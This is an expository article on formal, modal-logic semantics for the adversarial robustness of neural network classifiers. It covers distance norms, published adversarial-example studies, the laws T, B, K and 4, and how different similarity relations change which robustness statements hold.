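# Formal semantics for the adversarial robustness of neural network classifiers

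## Classifiers, adversarial examples and possible-worlds semantics

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit sign". It is robust at an input if it returns the same class for every input near that one. Many neural network classifiers are far from robust, and a change that a person would hardly notice, or would attribute to graffiti, can switch the class. Since 2019 a few researchers have used modal logic, the formal study of words such as "necessarily" and "possibly", to define robustness. They treat inputs (or, in one version, whole datasets) as possible worlds, and they read "necessarily" as roughly "at everything similar to this". Such a formal semantics specifies the conditions under which each sentence about a classifier's behaviour is true.

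### Classifiers and the distance between inputs

A classifier is a function f: X → C from an input space X, the set of inputs it may receive, to a finite set C of classes. A greyscale image with n pixels is a list of n brightness values, and so a point in n-dimensional space. A neural network first computes scores by passing these values through layers of simple arithmetic whose constants are set by training. A fixed rule then turns the scores into a class. The usual rule for many classes is to pick the one with the highest score, but a threshold is enough when there are only two. For example, Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, describes a stop-sign classifier that outputs "yes" when its score, between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.9.

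A typical network's scores vary continuously with the input, but the class it assigns changes abruptly. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the class changes, and each of them has inputs of different classes arbitrarily close to it. Any classifier that assigns more than one class on a connected input space must have a decision boundary, so having one is not a defect. The boundary is a problem when it runs close to inputs whose class should be beyond doubt.

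Closeness is usually measured with a norm, which assigns a size to each change. Suppose a two-pixel image, with brightness between 0 and 1, changes from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.53, 0.54). The L2 norm of this change is the square root of the summed squares, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.04. If "nearby" means "less than 0.045 away", the second image is nearby under L∞ but not under L2. The two norms can differ much more when images have more pixels. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test dataset, have 784 pixels, and a change of 0.01 to every pixel has size 0.01 under L∞ and 0.28 under L2.

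### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given a classifier f, an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in the permitted range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution by numerical optimisation. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. On AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Many of the altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training data, so the errors are difficult to attribute to the accidents of one training run.

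Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which left them barely readable to people, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes of only around 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change can therefore matter far more than its size, and a classifier that withstands plenty of random noise may still misclassify a nearby input. This is a good reason to define robustness over every nearby input, as most of the logics do, though one reading requires only most nearby inputs.

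The attacks described so far were carried out on image files. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to pass for graffiti. The network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. The result is limited because the network received images already cropped to the sign, while a car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene. The paper cites earlier experiments in which detectors resisted such attacks, but also later work in which the same group did attack one.

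Eykholt and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that is close to x, for instance in L2 or L∞ distance, and for which f(x′) differs from the ground truth, the class that x really belongs to. Checking the second condition requires somebody who knows the right class, usually a person looking at the picture. Most of the modal logics keep the distance condition but compare the classifier's output at x′ with its own output at x instead of the ground truth. This makes robustness much easier to formalise, but it also means that a classifier can be perfectly robust while giving wrong answers.

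### Modal logic from the beginning

Ordinary propositional logic builds sentences with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and the truth values of the parts determine the truth value of the whole. Modal logic adds an operator □, traditionally read as "necessarily", and the truth value of a sentence φ does not determine that of □φ. For example, "Dogs are dogs" and "Dogs are pets" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Modal Logic*).

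The remedy is to evaluate sentences at many points at once. A model M consists of a set of worlds, a relation R between them (the accessibility relation), and a valuation, which settles at which worlds each atomic sentence is true. Write M, s ⊨ φ for "φ is true at world s of model M". The connectives behave as usual at each world, and the new operators look along the relation:

- M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if M, t ⊨ φ for every world t accessible from s.
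- M, s ⊨ ◇φ if and only if M, t ⊨ φ for some world t accessible from s.

The second clause follows from the first, because ◇φ ("possibly φ") is short for ¬□¬φ. A sentence φ is valid in the model M, written M ⊨ φ, if it is true at every world in M.

Worlds can be simple objects, such as the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Suppose each has access to itself and the numbers next to it, and p is true at 1 and 2 but false at 3. Then □p is true at 1, which has access only to 1 and 2. It is false at 2 and 3, because both have access to 3, where p is false. ◇p is true at all three worlds, because each has access to 2, where p is true. So ◇p is valid in this model, while p and □p are not.

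The law K, □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), is valid in every model of this kind, whatever φ and ψ are, because if every accessible world satisfies both φ → ψ and φ, then every accessible world satisfies ψ. Other laws depend on the properties of the accessibility relation.

| Law | Formula | Property of the relation |
|---|---|---|
| T | □φ → φ | reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| B | φ → □◇φ | symmetric: if t is accessible from s, then s is accessible from t |
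| 4 | □φ → □□φ | transitive: if t is accessible from s and u from t, then u is accessible from s |

The reasoning behind each row is short. For T, if φ holds at every world accessible from s, and s is one of them, then φ holds at s. For B, suppose φ holds at s and take any t accessible from s. By symmetry s is accessible from t, so ◇φ holds at t, and since t was arbitrary □◇φ holds at s. For 4, anything that two steps from s can reach is also within one step, so whatever holds one step away also holds two steps away. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists T under the name M.)

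The row of three worlds has a reflexive and symmetric relation, so T and B hold there. Law 4 fails because □p is true at world 1 but false at world 2, which makes □□p false at world 1. If worlds are instead moments, and the accessible ones are the later ones, □φ means "it will always be the case that φ". Law 4 then holds because "later" is transitive, but T fails because no moment is later than itself, so what will always be true need not be true now. The relation determines which laws hold, so it matters a good deal which relation represents "similar".

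### Inputs as worlds, and who is speaking

Hornischer works with a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The worlds are the inputs, restricted to lists of pixel values that represent realistic images. The ten atomic sentences p₀ to p₉ are class statements, one for each digit. For example, M, s ⊨ p₂ means that the network classifies image s as a 2, where M is the network together with its input space and similarity relation. The similarity relation serves as the accessibility relation, so □p₂ is true at s if the network outputs 2 on every input relevantly similar to s. "Relevantly similar" can mean within a fixed distance, or within some distance, however small. Another option is to replace "every" with "with high probability under a random change".

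The statement M, s ⊨ p₂ is an outside observer's report that the network outputs 2 on s. It does not attribute a belief about the digit to the network. The difference is clearest with negation, since M, s ⊨ ¬p₂ means only that the network does not output 2 on s, not that the network contains a judgement "this is not a 2". Hornischer insists on this reading partly because talk of a network's beliefs is very hard to make precise.

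The warning is needed because in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, the same box means "the agent knows that", so it is easy to misread "the network robustly outputs 2" as "the network knows it is a 2". Where the literature does use a knowledge operator, the knower is human. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) uses the operator to express that "we", the people evaluating the classifier, can be confident of a property as long as the noise in the test data stays below a given level.

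Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, point out that a logic of this type leaves out the classifier's internal architecture and so applies to decision trees as well as to neural networks. But the class statement also leaves out the scores. An image on which "2" scores barely higher than "7" and an image on which it scores much higher both satisfy p₂, and no combination of ¬ and ∧ can distinguish them if the outputs agree. Only □ and ◇ can reflect the difference, and only through the classifier's outputs on neighbouring inputs.

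### The running example

A classifier with a single number as input is enough to compare the readings of □. The inputs are the numbers from 0 to 10, which could be measurements from a gauge, and the classes are "high" and "low". The classifier outputs "high" if the score g(x) = (x − 6)(x − 8.5)(x − 8.6) is greater than 0, and "low" otherwise. The ground truth is "high" for every input above 5.

| Inputs | Output | Ground truth |
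|---|---|---|
| [0, 5] | low | low |
| (5, 6] | low | high |
| (6, 8.5) | high | high |
| [8.5, 8.6] | low | high |
| (8.6, 10] | high | high |

A square bracket includes the endpoint and a round one excludes it, so the classifier outputs "low" at the endpoints 6, 8.5 and 8.6, which form the decision boundary. The class statement *high* is true at 7, and *low* is true at 3. Every input gets exactly one of the two classes, so *low* is equivalent to ¬*high*. The distance between two inputs x and y is |x − y| under both L2 and L∞.

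The classifier makes two kinds of mistake. Between 5 and 6, it is wrong because its boundary is in the wrong place. It outputs "low" at 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, so a small change to an input of 5.5 doesn't change the output. The pocket from 8.5 to 8.6 represents adversarial examples. At 8.45 the classifier correctly outputs "high", but adding 0.1 to the input changes the output to "low", although the ground truth is still "high". The score at 8.55 is only about −0.006, compared with 0.6 at 8 and 8.4 at 10. A tester who draws inputs evenly from the whole range will hit the pocket about once in a hundred draws.

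The pocket follows a picture proposed by Szegedy and colleagues, in which adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds. This picture is doubtful as an account of real networks. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports later work that rejected the idea of small regions and conjectured that adversarial examples fill large, high-dimensional ones. Inputs on a line can also be perturbed in only two directions, so the example cannot reproduce the experimental finding that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size. The example is meant to test definitions, and it is less extreme than an earlier toy classifier. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a classifier on the real numbers whose adversarial examples are rational numbers. Since there are rational numbers arbitrarily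 close to any number, every neighbourhood of an input contains adversarial examples, however small it is. In the present example, every input less than 0.05 from 8.45 is safe, so whether the classifier counts as robust there depends on the distance a definition requires.

### Chronology

Kawamoto's July 2019 paper treats datasets as possible worlds and covers accuracy and fairness as well as robustness. Kawamoto knew of no earlier work that expressed such statistical properties of machine learning in logical formulas. The extended version, *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, April 2020), reinterprets the modal operators as ways of transforming and testing datasets. It also adds generalisation error (performance on data the classifier has not seen) and further notions of fairness.

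The approach that treats single inputs as worlds originated separately, in a chapter on stability in general in Hornischer's doctoral thesis, *Dynamical Systems via Domains*, defended in Amsterdam in October 2021. There □ means "stably", and a property holds stably at a state if it also holds at all sufficiently similar states, such as states of the weather or inputs to an AI system. The chapter already includes the example of the stop sign with a sticker and a first version of an impossibility theorem. Hornischer's later article in *Synthese* (accepted in September 2025, 2026 volume) restates the theorem in terms of robustness and trustworthiness and adds the probabilistic reading to the two examined in the thesis. In July 2026 Pichler and Tagliaferri, who name that article as their main inspiration, gave a complete set of axioms for a logic based on its topological reading, under which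 a property need only hold within some distance, however small.

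## Robustness as truth at every input within a fixed distance

The most direct way to make "relevantly similar" precise is to fix a distance ε and count every input closer than ε as nearby. Work on verifying neural networks usually does this. For the digit classifier, Hornischer gives the example of the L2 norm with ε = 0.1. Under this definition, the laws of □ follow from the properties of distance.

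### The language and its truth clauses

The language has one class statement for each class. If φ and ψ are sentences, so are ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, □φ and Uφ. The other symbols are abbreviations: φ ∨ ψ for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), φ → ψ for ¬φ ∨ ψ, Eφ for ¬U¬φ, and ◇φ as before.

A model M consists of an input space X, a classifier f and a distance d. The distance has to be a metric: it is zero only between an input and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct way, so d(s, u) ≤ d(s, t) + d(t, u) (the triangle inequality). L2 and L∞ both qualify, and the clauses are the same whichever one uses:

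- M, s ⊨ p if and only if f assigns s to class p.
- M, s ⊨ ¬φ if and only if M, s ⊨ φ does not hold.
- M, s ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if M, s ⊨ φ and M, s ⊨ ψ.
- M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if M, s′ ⊨ φ for every s′ in X with d(s, s′) < ε.
- M, s ⊨ Uφ if and only if M, s′ ⊨ φ for every s′ in X.

The truth of Uφ does not depend on s, so Uφ is true at any given input if and only if φ is valid in M. Both □ and U range only over X. If X contains only realistic images, an unrealistic image cannot count against robustness, however close it is to an image in X.

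In the running example with ε = 1, □*high* is true at 7.2, because every input strictly between 6.2 and 8.2 gets "high". It is false at 8, because the nearby inputs include the pocket from 8.5 to 8.6.

| Sentence | True on |
|---|---|
| *high* | (6, 8.5) and (8.6, 10] |
| □*high* | [7, 7.5] and [9.6, 10] |
| □□*high* | nowhere |
| *low* | [0, 6] and [8.5, 8.6] |
| □*low* | [0, 5] |
| □□*low* | [0, 4] |
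| *high* ∧ ◇*low* | (6, 7), (7.5, 8.5) and (8.6, 9.6) |

The last row contains the inputs where the classifier outputs "high" but a change smaller than 1 can switch it to "low". The intervals with output "high" have a total length of 3.9, and the output is robust on only 0.9 of that. Of the remaining 3, the boundary at 6 accounts for 1 and the pocket, though only 0.1 wide, accounts for 2.

### "Less than" or "at most"

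Verification papers usually require the distance to be "at most ε". *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) considers all inputs z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ d, where x is an image, and calls the network not robust at x if any of them has a different class from x. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses "at most ε" for robustness of the class and "less than ε" for a condition that limits how far the network's output values may move.

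In the running example, the change affects only endpoints. With "at most 1", □*high* holds on (7, 7.5) and (9.6, 10], and □*low* still holds on [0, 5]. Under the strict clause, the set where □φ is true always includes its boundary points, even if the set where φ is true does not. This is because the points closer than a to some member of a given set always form an open set, which contains none of its own boundary points (an opening exercise in Wolter and Zakharyaschev's 2005 paper *A Logic for Metric and Topology*). So ◇¬φ is true on an open set, and □φ is true on everything outside it.

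For digital images, it hardly matters whether the distance must be "less than ε" or "at most ε". If each pixel takes one of 256 values, only finitely many distances are possible, so "less than ε" means the same as "at most ε′", where ε′ is the largest possible distance below ε.

### Which laws hold

Law T, □φ → φ, holds because d(s, s) = 0, so every input is within the fixed distance of itself. So a classifier that robustly outputs "high" at an input also outputs "high" there.

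Law K, □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), holds for any relation and allows reasoning inside □. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with the classes "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" returns one class per input, so *stop* → ¬*yield* is true at every input. Then □(*stop* → ¬*yield*) is also true at every input, and by K so is □*stop* → □¬*yield*.

Law B, φ → □◇φ, holds because distance is symmetric. It implies that if the output at s is "low", no input near s is robustly "high", because each has a "low" input near it, namely s. The single adversarial example 8.55 thus prevents every "high" input between 7.55 and 9.55 from being robust. B can fail for measures of distance that are not symmetric, such as the flight times between London and Tokyo that Kutz, Wolter and colleagues mention in *Logics of metric spaces*.

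B also has an equivalent form, ◇□φ → φ, which means that if φ holds robustly at some nearby input, then φ holds here. It follows that inputs with different robust classes cannot be too close together. Suppose p holds robustly at s and a different class q holds robustly at t. No input can be near both, since it would have to belong to both classes. On a line, the midpoint between s and t is near both whenever they are less than 2ε apart, so they must be at least 2ε apart. The running example attains this bound, because the last robustly "low" input is 5 and the first robustly "high" one is 7. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove a similar lemma for classifiers on n-dimensional space in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. The 2ε bound requires the midpoint to be an input. An equal blend of an image of a 2 and an image of a 7 may not be a realistic image, and if X excludes it, the laws guarantee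 a distance of only ε.

Law 4, □φ → □□φ, fails because nearness is not transitive. The input 7.2 is near 7.9, and 7.9 is near 8.5, but 7.2 and 8.5 are 1.3 apart. So □*high* is true at 7.2 but false at 7.9, which makes □□*high* false at 7.2. A classifier can therefore be robust at an input without being robust at every input near it. Each further □ in front of *low* shrinks the set of inputs where the formula is true. □*low* holds up to 5, □□*low* holds up to 4, and with seven boxes the formula holds nowhere.

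### What the formulas express

Whether p is true at an input depends on one output of the classifier, while whether □p is true there depends on infinitely many. Running the classifier once settles whether *high* is true at 8. No finite number of runs can settle □*high* at 7.2 without further knowledge of the classifier, because some nearby inputs always remain untested.

Definitions of local robustness often name no class. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson call a model locally robust at x if it makes the same prediction at every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. Apart from the use of ≤, this amounts to □p₁ ∨ □p₂ ∨ … ∨ □pₖ, where p₁ to pₖ are all the classes. Wurm distinguishes this some-class version from the version with a fixed class, □pⱼ. The some-class question cannot always be reduced to the fixed-class one by running the network at x and then asking about the class that comes out. For some activation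 functions, such as certain S-shaped curves, a computer cannot always determine exactly which of two outputs is larger.

The position of the box matters when a formula contains "or". □(p ∨ q) means that every nearby input gets p or q, though different inputs may get different labels, whereas □p ∨ □q means that all nearby inputs get p or all of them get q. In the running example, □(*high* ∨ *low*) is true everywhere because *high* and *low* are the only classes, but □*high* ∨ □*low* is false at 8.

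The weaker formula is sometimes the one a user should want. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) argue that not all adversarial examples are equally bad. Mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is understandable, and either label may do for a satellite image that shows both a highway and a pasture. They let the designer list sets of classes that may border on each other. Their condition, affinity robustness, is a bit stronger than □(*leopard* ∨ *jaguar*). For some number k, the k highest-scoring classes must form the same set at every nearby input, and that set must lie within one of the permitted sets. Suppose the top two classes are leopard and jaguar, in that order, at one input, but jaguar and lynx, in that order, at a neighbour. The formula can still be true because the top class is a leopard or a jaguar at both inputs, but the set of the top two has changed. Class statements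 describe only the top class, so expressing the full condition would take extra atomic sentences about the ranking.

□¬q means that no nearby input gets class q, so it expresses resistance to a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class. *DeepSafe* (2017) introduced this idea as "targeted robustness" because full robustness may be too strong a requirement for many networks. If small changes can make a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign but never as a speed limit sign, □*stop* is false while □¬*speed limit* is true, and the second fact may matter more for a car. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists both the targeted and untargeted properties. Since every input gets exactly one class, p is equivalent to the conjunction of ¬q for all the other classes q. By K, □p is then equivalent to the conjunction of all the □¬q, so resisting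 untargeted attacks is equivalent to resisting every targeted attack.

### Local and global robustness

Whether □p is true at s depends only on inputs near s. Hornischer therefore calls a behaviour φ globally robust if φ → □φ is valid in the model, that is, if U(φ → □φ) is true. For the digit 2, this requires the network to output 2 robustly on every realistic image where it outputs 2. It does not require the network to output 2 on any particular image. In the running example, U(*high* → □*high*) is false because of the input 8, and U(*low* → □*low*) is false because of 5.5.

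Hornischer proves that on a connected input space only trivial behaviour can meet this demand. For much the same reason, Leino and colleagues change the definition. Their classifier has an extra output, ⊥, for "no answer". It counts as globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different ordinary classes, meaning classes other than ⊥. In the modal language this is U(p → □¬q) for every pair of different ordinary classes p and q.

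One way to build such a classifier is to answer only where the original classifier is robust at half the distance. In the running example with ε = 1, the new classifier outputs "low" on [0, 5.5], "high" on [6.5, 8] and [9.1, 10], and no answer elsewhere. The nearest "low" and "high" inputs are exactly 1 apart, which the strict clause permits. The classifier gives no answer on about a fifth of the range, including the whole pocket, but it still outputs "low" between 5 and 5.5, where the ground truth is "high". A classifier that never answers would also satisfy the definition, so the definition is useful only together with an accuracy requirement.

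*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness. One definition it lists limits how far the network's output values may change, and statements about the predicted class cannot express that limit.

### One operator for every distance

A single ε is often too rigid. Kutz, Sturm and colleagues (2002), in *Axiomatizing distance logics*, give every distance its own operator. They had geography in mind: one of their examples expresses that everywhere within 7 miles of a house there is public transport within 2 miles. Write □ₐ for the fixed-distance operator with ε = a. A larger distance makes a stronger statement, so □ᵣφ → □ₐφ holds whenever a ≤ r. The law that replaces 4 is

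□ₐ₊ᵣφ → □ₐ□ᵣφ.

To prove this, suppose φ is true at every input closer than a + r to s. Take any t closer than a to s, and any u closer than r to t. By the triangle inequality, d(s, u) ≤ d(s, t) + d(t, u) < a + r, so φ is true at u. Since u was arbitrary, □ᵣφ is true at t, and since t was arbitrary, □ₐ□ᵣφ is true at s. Kutz and colleagues state the result for "at most" instead of "closer than", and the proof is the same. Robustness therefore carries over to nearby inputs, but at a smaller distance. In the running example, □₂*low* is true at 3.5, so every input closer than 1 to 3.5 is robustly "low" at distance 1.

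The converse, □ₐ□ᵣφ → □ₐ₊ᵣφ, holds on the interval from 0 to 10, because any input less than a + r away can be reached by a step shorter than a followed by one shorter than r. It fails if the input space has gaps. If the only inputs are 0 and 1.5, two steps shorter than 1 starting from 0 reach only 0, so □₁□₁φ at 0 requires φ only at 0, while □₂φ at 0 also requires φ at 1.5.

### Axioms and decidability

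The laws T, B and K are all there is for a single □, as long as one asks for laws that hold in every metric space. More precisely, every such law follows from these three by ordinary propositional reasoning and the rule that if φ is a law, so is □φ. Logicians call the resulting system KTB, and it is the logic of all reflexive and symmetric relations. The reason why distance adds nothing to it is a simple construction. Take any reflexive symmetric relation and set the distance between two different worlds to 1 if they are related and to 2 if they are not. The triangle inequality holds, since 1 + 1 is already 2. With ε = 1.5, the nearby worlds are exactly the related ones, so any formula that fails for some reflexive symmetric relation also fails in some metric space. (Kutz, Wolter and colleagues use the same metric for a different purpose, to encode graphs.)

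The additional axioms for the universal operator U are Uφ → φ, Uφ → UUφ, φ → UEφ and Uφ → □φ. *On Modal Logics of Connectedness in Metric Spaces* (Harding and Shapirovsky, 2026) gives the general system, including U, for any set of distances. Systems with several distances also include versions of the triangle law as axioms.

A logic is decidable if a program can determine, for any formula, whether it is a law. This is a different question from whether a given network satisfies □p at a given image, and good news about one is not good news about the other. For the logics of metric spaces the answer depends on what the operators can express:

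- Kutz and colleagues have operators for "everywhere within distance a" and "everywhere farther away than a", and Uφ is simply the conjunction of the two. They prove that their axioms are complete, that any formula which is not a law fails in some finite space, and that the logic is decidable if the distances are rational numbers.
- Wolter and Zakharyaschev combine "less than a" and "at most a" with U and an operator for "throughout some neighbourhood, however small". This logic is still decidable, but the problem is EXPTIME-complete: exponential time suffices and polynomial time does not.
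- Decidability is lost when the language can describe rings, as Kutz, Wolter and colleagues show in *Logics of metric spaces*. An example is "every input between 0.7 and 0.9 away gets *high*", which is true at 8 in the running example even though the pocket lies closer than that.

These results concern all metric spaces, but images are points in n-dimensional space, where extra laws hold. *On distance logics of Euclidean spaces* (Agnew, Gutierrez-Hougardy and colleagues, 2025) studies the single operator "at every point closer than 1" under the ordinary straight-line distance. Take three classes p, q and r. On a line, no input can be near all three of the following: a p-input robust against q and r, a q-input robust against p and r, and an r-input robust against p and q. Those three inputs would have to be at least 1 apart, and an open interval of length 2 has no room for three such points.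 A disc in the plane has room for five, so the law fails there, but a similar law with six classes holds. Agnew and colleagues show that each added dimension invalidates some laws, so no two dimensions have the same logic. A law of this kind still holds if X is only part of the space, since removing inputs does not create room.

The logic of this operator is decidable on the line. Agnew and colleagues list its decidability in two or more dimensions as an open question, and Harding and Shapirovsky know of no complete set of axioms for any of these spaces, including the line. For a classifier of 784-pixel images under the L2 norm, the laws of KTB therefore all hold, but they are not a complete list.

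## Which inputs count as similar

A proof that □*stop* holds at an image guarantees the class only for images that count as similar to it, so the proof's value depends on which images those are. Hornischer leaves "relevantly similar" open in the general definition because the right choice may depend on where the model runs, what kind of attack it faces and how much safety depends on its output. Engineers who define similarity by a distance still have to choose which one to use (L0, the number of changed pixels, is another common option), and Hornischer notes that this choice is generally considered an open problem.

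The general truth clause for □ works with any accessibility relation on the inputs. Axiom K holds for every such relation, but T, B and 4 hold only for some. Changing the relation can therefore change both what a robustness statement means and what follows from it.

### Relations other than distance

Rotation behaves much like a norm ball. Let t be accessible from s if t is s turned by at most 10 degrees. A turn of 0 degrees changes nothing, so the relation is reflexive and axiom T holds. Turning the image back undoes a turn, so the relation is symmetric and axiom B holds. Two turns of 10 degrees make 20, so the relation is not transitive and axiom 4 fails. On a pixel grid, B holds only approximately, because a turn blurs the image slightly and the reverse turn doesn't restore every pixel. Without the 10-degree limit, the relation becomes transitive and axiom 4 holds, but a 6 turned by 180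 degrees is a 9, so an accurate digit classifier could never be robust on a 6.

For changes in lighting, Hornischer suggests that two pictures are similar if they show the same scene under different conditions. "Shows the same scene as" is an equivalence relation (reflexive, symmetric and transitive), so T, B and 4 all hold, and the resulting logic is S5. This relation divides the inputs into separate groups, and □φ is true at s if φ is true at every input in s's group.

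A program has no direct access to the scene, so a tester might instead multiply every brightness value by some factor. Factors from 0.8 to 1.25 give a symmetric relation, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. Factors from 0.8 to 1.2 do not, because reversing a factor of 0.8 takes a factor of 1.25, which is outside the range. B then fails, probably without anyone intending it. If the only permitted change is darkening, by any amount, the relation is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, so T and 4 hold but B fails.

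For text, Hornischer proposes that inputs are similar when they are synonymous. Sameness of meaning is again an equivalence relation, but substitution from a thesaurus is not. A thesaurus may pair "inexpensive" with "cheap", and "cheap" with "shoddy", although "shoddy", unlike "inexpensive", is a criticism of a phone. If the thesaurus lists every pair in both directions, allowing one substitution gives a relation that is symmetric but not transitive, so T and B hold but 4 does not. Allowing any number of substitutions would restore 4, but a classifier of product reviews would then count as robust only if it gave the same class to a review calling a phone inexpensive and one calling it shoddy.

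Some attackers can make edits in only one direction. Someone with stickers can add marks to a stop sign but can't remove its paint, and a malware author can add unused code to a program but can't delete the code that does the damage. If the attacker can add as much as they like, the similarity relation is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, so axioms T and 4 hold and B fails.

In the running example, B fails if an attacker can raise the gauge's reading by less than 1 but cannot lower it. Then □*high* is true on (6, 7.5] and (8.6, 10], whereas the two-sided relation with ε = 1 made it true only on [7, 7.5] and [9.6, 10]. The input 6.1 is now robustly "high" even though 6 gets "low", because the attacker cannot get from 6.1 to 6. Law 4 also fails, because the attacker can raise the reading only by a limited amount. One-way edits make global robustness easier to achieve. A classifier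 that outputs "high" exactly above 8.6 satisfies U(*high* → □*high*) without being constant, since raising a high reading never makes it low. It does not satisfy U(*low* → □*low*), but the designer of a malware detector may need only the first guarantee, with "malicious" in place of "high".

An attacker may control only part of the input. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, describe this with a mask, a list of zeros and ones that fixes some coordinates and leaves others free, such as the pixels of a person's glasses. The similarity relation is an equivalence relation if the free coordinates can take any value, but it is no longer transitive if the size of the change is limited in some norm. The paper argues more generally that the search for adversarial examples should cover meaningful changes to the data and consider the whole system, since not every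 misclassification makes a self-driving car cause harm.

| t is accessible from s if … | Symmetric | Transitive | Laws besides K |
|---|---|---|---|
| t is closer than ε to s | yes | no | T, B |
| t is s turned by at most 10 degrees | yes | no | T, B |
| t shows the same scene as s | yes | yes | T, B, 4 |
| t is s darkened by any amount | no | yes | T, 4 |
| t means the same as s | yes | yes | T, B, 4 |
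| t is s with at most one thesaurus substitution | yes | no | T, B |
| t is s with anything added | no | yes | T, 4 |
| t is s with a limited amount added | no | no | T |
| t agrees with s on the masked coordinates | yes | yes | T, B, 4 |

A formula can also combine two relations. If □ʳ stands for small rotations and □ⁿ for small changes to the pixels, □ʳ□ⁿp means the class is still p after any small rotation followed by any small change to the pixels.

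### How a norm ball differs from human judgement

A norm ball can exclude changes that people ignore and include changes that alter the ground truth. For example, a white vertical line on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long, looks like a 1 to anybody. Moving the line one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. The size of this change is √40, or about 6.3, under L2 and 1, the maximum, under L∞. Adding a white bar of nine pixels to the top of the original line instead produces a drawing that could pass for a 7, but the L2 size of that change is only √9 = 3. Any L2 ball around the original 1 that is large enough to include the shifted 1 therefore also includes the 7.

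*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same criticism in general terms. It points out that a slight rotation or shift can be nearly invisible yet large in every usual norm, while a change with a small norm can alter what people see. These norms weight all pixels equally, but people pay more attention to some, such as those that form edges.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that no choice of ε works for an input if some harmless change to it is larger than ε*, the size of the smallest change that gives it a different ground truth. If ε is below ε*, a classifier can satisfy the robustness requirement and still misclassify the harmlessly changed input, and if ε is above ε*, the requirement forces the classifier to assign the original class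 to an input that belongs to another. In the drawing, ε* is at most 3 and the harmless shift has size 6.3. The same problem occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one photograph, a change of L2 size 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

In the running example with ε = 1, □*low* is true at 4.5, and the classifier correctly outputs "low" there. The robustness statement guarantees that it also outputs "low" at the nearby input 5.3, which is an error because the ground truth there is "high". The same happens at every input above 4 and up to 5.

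Extra atomic sentences for the ground truth make the difference explicit. Write p⁺ for "the ground truth here is p". Three statements are then easy to confuse:

- □p: every nearby input gets class p.
- □(p⁺ → p): every nearby input that truly belongs to p gets class p.
- □(p → p⁺): every nearby input that gets class p truly belongs to it.

At 4.5, with *low* for p, the first two statements are true and the third is false. The second matches the textbook definition in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), which requires an adversarial example to be close to the original and have the same ground truth. If □p⁺ holds, the ground truth is p throughout the ball, so the third statement is true and the first two are equivalent. Checking □p then gives the same result as checking against the ground truth. Most work on robustness relies on □p⁺, and choosing a small ε makes it more likely to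 hold.

### Invariance-based adversarial examples

Inputs like 5.3 are called invariance-based adversarial examples. These are changed inputs that the classifier still assigns to the original class although the ground truth has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that for almost any image in MNIST and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) one can alter the content that determines its class without altering the network's internal activations. Those changes could be of any size. Tramèr and colleagues add a limit on the distance, since otherwise the attack would be trivial, with any picture of another digit that the classifier labels an 8 counting as an attack on every 8. They also require the changed image to belong to some real class, so an unrecognisable image does not count.

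Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give simple examples of robust classifiers that make invariance-based errors. A classifier that always returns the same class is perfectly robust but gets every input of another class wrong. A less extreme classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black, then passes the result to a network. Most small changes to an MNIST digit disappear in the first step, which makes the classifier very robust under L∞. But an image of a 1 and an image that people read as a 4 can be identical after that step, in which case any network gives them the same class.

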